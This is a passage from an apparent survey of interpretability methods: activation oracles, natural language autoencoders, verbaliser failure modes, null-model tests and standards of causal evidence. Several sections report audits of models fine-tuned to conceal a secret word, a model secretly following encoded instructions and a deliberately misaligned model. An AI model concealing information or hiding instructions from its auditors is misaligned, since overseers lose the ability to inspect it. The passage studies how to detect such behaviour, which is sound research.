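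To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers changed them. In a swap, they measured how far an activation extends along the directions for two words, then exchanged the two values and left everything else unchanged. An activation with values of 3 for "rabbit" and 0 for "mouse" would then have 0 and 3. They also suppressed the lens directions as a group. The model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. The suppression result is better evidence that the model uses these directions than any readout, but it applies to them as a group, so a particular word on a particular prompt still needs its own test.

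The paper compares these representations to the "global workspace" that one theory of the brain associates with conscious access, but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept whose name takes several tokens, such as "global warming", might have no direction of its own. A reader would then have to recognise it from separate words such as "climate" and "warming". The paper describes extensions for longer phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares its own lenses with another solution, Oracle Lens, in which a trained model writes a phrase for each activation.

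### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. They use it as follows:

1. Run the original model on a text and store its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each stored activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
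3. After the oracle's second layer, add each stored activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The scaling allows one oracle to accept activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in length, but it throws away the length itself.

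The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, which needed no labels, the oracle had to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

The group then tested the oracles on secrets that appeared nowhere in the text. Other researchers had fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. In a second test, where a larger Llama model secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than the best method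 that needs no activations, which was to have the model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports less success using the released Qwen3 oracles on new tasks. Their answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the answers contained confident but made-up details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data reduced both problems modestly but significantly.

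### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle to answer questions, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbaliser writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

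$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\big],$$

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. Both models start as copies of the one under study, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it has to rebuild. Reinforcement learning favours the descriptions from which the reconstructor gets closest. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the pair needs no separate step to label features.

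As with sparse autoencoders, the researchers measure quality by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2\big]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If the average squared distance from $\bar h$ is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The researchers first trained the pair on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

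The group returned to the couplet about the carrot with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

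The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but the result is good evidence that "rabbit" in the description corresponded to something the model used. The description also contained a line about a white jacket and painting in the summer, which has nothing to do with the couplet. The edit didn't test whether that line corresponded to anything the model used.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such false details confabulations. A description usually gets the theme right, but for a text about a dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them in other ways. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker,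 which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses into English.

### What reconstruction rewards

The training objective doesn't require a description to be true. The reconstructor contains the early layers of the model under study, so it could compute much the same activation from a description that only repeated the prompt, even though a reader would learn nothing new from that description.

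In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how well activations can be reconstructed from repeated text. They trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, without any description, and it reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64. An autoencoder that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Much of a high FVE may therefore come from quoting the text. Bazzani and Mossing don't think this is a major problem yet, because the descriptions still did well on their other tests.

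A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models for Qwen3-8B. Chalnev generated descriptions of 1,000 activations, rebuilt an activation from each description and looked for the closest original. This found the correct activation 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Yet when a text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The test can miss such errors because a description only has to fit its own activation better than the other 999.

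Chalnev also had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions alone, and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the activations. The results are for the last token of each text.

| Subject of the question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of a person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Whether a news item is about sport | 94.2% | 91.5% |
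| Past tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Training on text in several languages raised the last figure to 78.5%. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, as they did in the comparisons with SAE features, but the activations still contained information that the descriptions left out. Chalnev recommends training a probe if you know what you want to ask.

The same loss is clearer in arithmetic. Chalnev took activations from the end of expressions such as "4 * 7 =". On problems with two-digit answers, none of 50 descriptions gave the exact answer, although a probe could read its first digit perfectly. The descriptions mostly gave numbers like 5, 10 or 12 regardless of the problem. A better verbaliser could mislead in a different way, because it might recover "4 * 7" from the activation, do the multiplication itself, and report 28 whether or not the model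 had computed it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much a description rules out. He took descriptions from one released autoencoder and altered one claim in each to assert something absent from the conversation. He then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and compared them with the real one. The original description produced a closer activation than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It produced a closer one than its altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is consistent with guessing.

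A human reader would probably do worse, because they would have no real activation to compare with the descriptions. But the paper is a draft, uses 35 altered descriptions, and treats the verbaliser's own description as correct, although such descriptions often contain errors. Still, the result is consistent with the training objective, which does not require a description to rule out similar alternatives.

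### The activation or the text?

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls a more general objection "text inversion". Much of an oracle's training is predicting the tokens near an activation, so the oracle can recover the nearby text and answer from that. An oracle that recovers "The film was not good" can call the sentiment negative even if the model under study never computed it.

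*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether verbalisers reveal anything we couldn't learn without access to the model's internals. The researchers tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for an ordinary model, while LIT, which activation oracles build on, trains the verbaliser first. They asked the verbalisers about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, they gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, with no activations.

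| Average score | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

If the text alone does this well on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show that a verbaliser extracts anything more from the activations. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question and worse on the two about athletes, so reconstructing the text could account for most of LIT's success, but perhaps not all of it.

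In further tests, the verbaliser and the model under study had learned different facts. The verbalisers often answered from their own knowledge. If a verbaliser has learned where Alice comes from and the model under study hasn't, a confident answer about Alice reflects the verbaliser's knowledge, not the other model's.

Some newer results are hard to explain by text inversion. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave identical text to three copies of each of four models, with each copy fine-tuned to conceal a different word. The descriptions of a copy's activations named its own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same each time, the difference must have come from the activations.

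Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, created activations that no text had produced by adding and subtracting the activations for single words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman". They then checked whether the description of the result mentioned the word that completes the analogy, such as "queen". It did 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when descriptions of the third word's activation alone ("woman" in this example) never mentioned the answer, descriptions of the combination did 77% to 82% of the time.

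Verbalisers can evidently recover information from an activation that isn't in the surrounding text. But in both experiments the verbaliser only had to produce a single word, and in the first, fine-tuning had built that word into the model. These results don't show that verbalisers can describe a model's computation.

### When a description beats the text

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that an ordinary model represents but can't report. They removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. They worded each question 32 ways. They gave Qwen either the document or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the document. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

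Qwen did worse with the text itself, so paraphrasing the text can't explain this result. But the verbaliser may simply have learned to make better guesses about writers, because its training began with notes in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out useful features of a text. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Qwen with similar training on text alone. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions can add less when the model is more capable.

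Training the autoencoder for longer didn't always help. All the tests improved during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, reconstruction kept getting better while two tests got worse. One was the question about a book's period. The other checked whether the description, taken just before Qwen answered a mathematics problem, mentioned a plausible way of solving it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such details don't help much with reconstruction. A description can have at most 150 tokens, so further training may replace these details with whatever helps more.

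The researchers also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, using another language model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. Doing it only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere, apart from lower sensitivity to concepts they had injected.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

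One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. They connect this to a broader finding in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether translations of activations help predict what a model will do when the prompt changes.

Their method starts from odd behaviour in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original transcript and a proposed edit, such as renaming the parameters, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted the right answer as "yes"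 if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved the rate by at most 15.

The baseline predictor had only the transcript. Other predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or labelled SAE features, up to five times per question. None of the three tools improved predictions over the baseline. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

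The tools changed some predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but much less often included a statement that one caused the other. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included such a statement for only 0.6%.

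This makes sense if an activation mainly records what the model represented on one prompt. Finding out what would happen with other parameter names requires a second run, which the test didn't allow because it would have revealed the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the descriptions were false, and it doesn't contradict the secret-word experiments, where the answer was in the activations but not in the transcript. In an audit of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with access to an autoencoder identified the root cause more often than agents without one. But a capable reader who already has the transcript benefits from a description only if it adds information.

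### Blind spots and confidence

A verbaliser can also fail to mention something that it represents. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that concealed a secret word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf", though they had expected that it might become especially good at this. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

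Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that didn't output it, so the oracles had apparently learned to leave it out. One possible reason is that the word's trace was present throughout their training but never helped them answer the training questions. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it, and training an oracle on the model being audited could make such omissions more likely.

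An auditor can also miss something by reading the wrong tokens. Descriptions average about 130 tokens each, so describing every position in a long transcript is slow. Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of their four datasets, reading 5% of the positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of reading them all. They chose those positions from the structure of the chat, such as who was speaking, without running the model.

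An oracle's answer comes with no indication of how likely it is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating this on four oracles, again with secret words. Listing the possible answers in advance and having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy on every oracle and best separated right answers from wrong ones. But this only works if the auditor can think of the possible answers, and a verbaliser is attractive because it might report something nobody thought to look for.

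## What must an explanation show before it counts as faithful?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a December 2025 paper since revised, takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional scenes. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty comes out positive when there is nothing to find.

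The paper reports a similar result from a language model. The researchers gave BERT, a model Google released in 2018, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence, split them into components, and checked whether each component at each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the model was untrained.

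Luck can explain the correlations. With 12 layers and, say, 50 components per layer, there are 600 tests, and about 30 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would usually leave none. But a probe can succeed on a random network for a reason other than luck. The network still gives each word its own vector, so the average of the vectors in a sentence is a rough record of its words, and a probe with enough examples can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this effect, because the pattern is real even though it doesn't come from anything the network learned.

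### Four kinds of failure

The researchers distinguish four failures, which call for different remedies:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another dataset, random seed or setting, or it comes from running many tests without a correction.
- Poor fit: even the best explanation of the permitted type describes the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
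- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher measures whether a probe can read a property and reports that the network computes with it.

The random BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch. More data reduces estimation error, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results for every experiment of the kind performed. The researchers therefore consider non-identifiability the deepest of these problems.

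### An explanation as a simpler model

Their proposal is to treat an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers questions about it. Before fitting one, a researcher declares which questions count and how much (written $\mu$), which types of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer ($D$). The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(A(q),\, A_e(q)\big)\big],$$

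where $A(q)$ is the network's real answer to question $q$ and $A_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts.

Suppose the explanation of a sentiment classifier is the rule "take the adjective's sentiment and reverse it if 'not' applies". The researcher declares 100 questions of equal weight. Sixty are about the label the model gives to a new review, and 40 are about the label it gives after the researcher swaps the activations that supposedly hold the negation. If the rule gets all 60 ordinary questions and 30 of the 40 swap questions right, its error is 10/100, or 0.10. If the researcher had declared only the ordinary questions, the same rule would have an error of 0. Whether 0.10 is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for, so the researcher should also state how much error is tolerable.

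Several familiar scores are special cases of this scheme. A probe's error rate is $L_\mu$ when every question asks for a label, and interchange intervention accuracy is $1 - L_\mu$ when every question is a swap. Fit is poor when even the best allowed explanation has high error. For example, a list of single-word scores can't capture the interaction in "not good", however much data is used.

An explanation is identifiable if it has a lower error than every other explanation, except those that differ from it only in ways the researcher has declared unimportant. In the paper's small example, a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Three candidate explanations are that the output comes from A alone, from B alone, or from both.

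| Question | Network's output | "A alone" | "B alone" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input is 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations answer the two ordinary questions correctly. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, since "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple. The two interventions rule out every explanation except "both". If some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of candidates with perfect scores, so asking fewer questions can't help identify the right explanation.

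Distinguishing redundant pathways like these requires more interventions. If the problem is instead that too many probes or attribution scores fit the same data, the remedy is to allow fewer types of explanation, such as linear probes only. We know which interventions to try in the tiny network, but in a large model, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem. A researcher who can't separate the candidates should report them all ("either pathway suffices") instead of picking one.

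A weakness of the framework, which the researchers acknowledge, is that someone can declare the questions that favour the explanation they already prefer. Disclosing the questions lets readers notice this but doesn't prevent it.

### A test against random networks

A null-model test asks how often a method would do this well on a system that lacks the mechanism. Suppose a probe for sentiment scores 80% on a trained model. The researcher repeats the whole analysis, including training the probe, on 99 copies of the model with random weights. The probes on these copies average 68%, and none reaches 80%. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

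$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1} = \frac{1 + 0}{99 + 1} = 0.01.$$

The added 1s count the trained model as one of the 100 networks. If training had made no difference, each network would be equally likely to come top, so the trained model would come top one time in 100.

The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. Accuracy with the trained model's activations is 80%, compared with 68% for random networks and 50% for guessing. Training can therefore account for 12 points. The 30-point difference from guessing measures how much better than guessing someone can do with the activations. Both differences concern what the activations encode, and neither shows whether the model uses that information.

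The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 of them, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is low enough to pass one test at the 5% level. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 needs at least 239 random networks before any layer can pass.

Some familiar results looked weaker when the researchers applied this test to real probes. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Beating guessing is therefore very weak evidence that a model represents a property. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the probes read an average over the whole sentence, which discards word order, and the later layers did show a growing advantage.

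The choice of null model also matters, because each one answers a different question.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Would the analysis find a pattern in meaningless labels? |
| All weights random | Did training contribute anything? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block random, the rest trained | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
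| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| A partly trained model | Had the structure already appeared at that stage? |
| Random circuits of the same size | Is this circuit better than an arbitrary one? |

A test on place names kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m but replaced its trained layers with random ones. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% from the output of the last random layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones by a modest but statistically clear margin. The model seems to build up some spatial information, but much of what a probe reads is already in the embeddings. Random rotation would be a useless null here, because a linear probe can rotate its weights to match, though it would be a severe test of a claim about individual neurons.

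Circuits should also be compared with null models. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit made of six of the 16 attention heads in a physics model that classifies sprays of particles. The circuit alone had an AUC of 0.953, and 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well. The formula above gives 9/201, or about 0.045, so the circuit is better than most sets of six heads. But there are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, and if the sample is representative, roughly 320 of them would do at least as well. It is therefore fair to call this a good circuit, but not the only one.

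Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that even interventions can succeed on a network with nothing to find, if the mapping between the network and the explanation is flexible enough. Other null tests have also exposed weak standards. Some saliency maps look much the same when the network's weights are random, and the partly random sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained still met the standard used to judge them.

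### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A null model can show that a result is more than an artefact, but the result may still not support the claim based on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level scheme. Its example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

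- Association: do certain activations go with refusals? If a probe predicts refusals, we can say that refusal is readable from that layer.
- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, we can say that this change affects refusals on the prompts tested. We can't yet call it the refusal mechanism or expect it to work on new attacks.
- Counterfactual: the model complied with one particular harmful request. Would it have refused if a certain activation had been different? An answer covers that run only.

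Evidence from one level doesn't generally settle a question at a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions.

Measuring an intervention's average effect doesn't establish the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a steering vector raises the number of refusals from 20 in 100 prompts to 60. It may have turned 40 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned 60 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers. The average is the same either way, so we can't use it to determine whether the vector would have stopped one particular harmful answer.

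Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about specific activations. A researcher can rerun a network with the same prompt and random seed, change one activation and see what happens, which is impossible with a patient in a drug trial. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To test whether a model would have refused if it had represented a request as dangerous, we need to know which change to the activations would make it represent the request that way without changing anything else it represents.

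In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the level of each claim's wording with the level of its method. For 53.5% of 185 claims, a reader could take the wording to assert more than the method shows. Typical cases were "the circuit" after a patching experiment and "encodes" after a probe. The figure falls to 47% when phrases that may only be conventional are not counted as overclaims. Many researchers, for example, use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

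"Causes" is also too vague, because a component can contribute to an output without being necessary for it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found SAE features that each responded to a particular name. Ablating one of these features reduced the relevant logit difference by about 0.7, so it did contribute. But the model's average margin was 3.73, and it was still correct on 98% of prompts after 15 such features were ablated at once. More selective features tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56). When the wording of the prompts changed, the features' activity was more stable than their effect on the answer. This is one researcher's study of a small, old model, but it shows why "active", "contributes" and "necessary" need separate tests.

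An explanation should also be right about where a component has no effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this to single weights. Ablating a weight should make the model worse on inputs where the explanation describes the weight as active, and should change nothing on inputs where it describes the weight as inactive. A vague description such as "helps with code" could meet the first condition but fail the second.

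### Models with a known answer

Researchers usually don't know a trained model's true mechanism, so they can test explanation methods on a model built to have a known one. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into transformer weights, with no training. For example, a program that reverses a list computes the mirror-image position for each place in the list, then copies the item from that position. Because the compiler assigns each step to particular components, researchers can check whether a circuit-finding method identifies the right ones.

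Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. By default, each variable in the program has its own coordinates in the residual stream, so there is no superposition, and the compiler doesn't need to add backup components. A method that relies on this tidiness could pass on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

Models trained to hide a secret word, such as those used to test activation oracles, are more realistic because they start from ordinary language models. But researchers have less ground truth to check an explanation against, because they know which word the model hides but not which components store it or how the model turns it into hints. A method that names the word has shown that it can recover the information, but not that it can explain the model's computation. A secret taught by fine-tuning may also leave a stronger trace than a tendency that emerged gradually during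 ordinary training.

Shared benchmarks help researchers choose a method by comparing methods on the same tasks. In MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested methods for finding circuits and methods for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm, using four tasks and five models. For finding variables, a supervised search for directions did best, and SAE features were no better than neurons. The correct circuits aren't known for the ordinary language models in the benchmark, so a circuit's score depends on how well the model's behaviour is preserved when only the circuit runs normally. Different circuits can all do well on such a test, as the example of units A and B shows.

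Researchers sometimes treat an earlier explanation as the correct answer when testing a method. Munigety checked a patching method against the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task and recovered the main heads. This successfully replicates the earlier result, but Wang and colleagues also found the circuit by patching, so an error common to both analyses would go unnoticed.

Suppose a method recovers 95 of 100 compiled programs. Its success rate is 95% for programs like those 100. A frontier model isn't a random draw from that collection, and some of what it does may not correspond to any short program, so 95% isn't the probability that an explanation of the frontier model is correct. Failure is more informative, because if a method can't find a simple mechanism that someone deliberately put there, we need a good reason to trust it where nobody knows the answer.

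### One true mechanism or a useful model?

On a realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm, and the researcher's job is to find it. Causal abstraction defines "implements" precisely. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% describes the network exactly, and a lower accuracy indicates how closely the algorithm approximates it.

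On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let people predict and control the model. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should pick measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by the results. One pragmatic test is whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

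The realist has the harder task, because one network can have many valid interpretations. In the toy networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, the median number of valid circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid way of matching an algorithm to their activations. However, networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid interpretations, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger but also have to do far more with the same components, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

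Pragmatists can't avoid the problem of rival explanations either. If a test set has no reviews like "not bad", a rule that misclassifies them can still pass, and a developer who relies on it will make those errors after release. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a test task supports a prediction about other conditions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail under those conditions. They cite probes on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed.

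The two views therefore differ mainly in how many rival explanations the evidence has to rule out. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier only requires recovering the activations up to changes that keep the two classes linearly separable. They also say that steering may need only the right group of directions, but editing a single fact requires the individual element. The pragmatic standard seems sufficient for a tool whose users can check it in the conditions where they will use it. It is much less reassuring for a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the explanation has to hold in situations that nobody has been able to test.

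### Are these standards too strict?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many null tests take little compute, in response to the complaint that they take too much. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes at most one extra run of the model, and 20 random networks are enough for a single test at the 5% level. This is convincing for probes, which train in minutes, but less so for sparse autoencoders or activation verbalisers, because repeating the analysis on 20 random networks means training the autoencoder or verbaliser 20 more times. With fewer repetitions, a researcher can still compare effect sizes but can't claim significance from this test.

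Strict standards could also discourage exploration, and interpretability is a young field that still needs surprising findings. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. In the study of rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the researchers followed up a surprising attribution graph with interventions before they claimed that the model plans. The graph justified further investigation but would have been weak evidence for that claim on its own.

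The best objection to comparing a random network to a dead salmon is that the salmon's brain contains no information about the photographs, while the network receives the text and its activations carry information about the words. A method that finds this information has made no mistake. The researchers largely accept this. They say their results on parts of speech don't show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it comes from the embeddings and survives random layers. They want people to report the trained model's advantage over the random one.

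Comparing a probe's performance on a trained model and a random network tests whether training made a property easier to decode, but not whether the model uses that property. A trained model may well use information that a random network would also preserve, such as the identity of each word. So if a probe does no better on the trained model than on the random network, that doesn't show that the model ignores the property. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the trained model.

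### Matching claims to evidence

These are minimum requirements, and each applies only to the prompts and models tested.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the property at this layer | The probe beats one trained on shuffled labels, on new data | It does no better than with shuffled labels |
| Training made the property easier to read | The probe beats the same analysis on random networks | Random networks do as well |
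| The model uses the property | Changing it changes the output as predicted, more than equally strong random changes do | The output stays the same, even with possible backups ablated |
| This component is necessary | Ablating it removes the behaviour | The behaviour survives |
| This is the only circuit of its kind | A search of the declared alternatives finds no other that passes the same tests | A different circuit passes them |
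| The model follows this algorithm | Swaps give the predicted outputs under a simple mapping that fails on random networks | Swaps that should change the output don't |
| The stated reason names everything that mattered | Edits to facts it omits leave the answer unchanged | Editing an omitted fact changes the answer |
| The explanation will hold elsewhere | It predicts behaviour on kinds of input not used to find it | Its predictions fail there |
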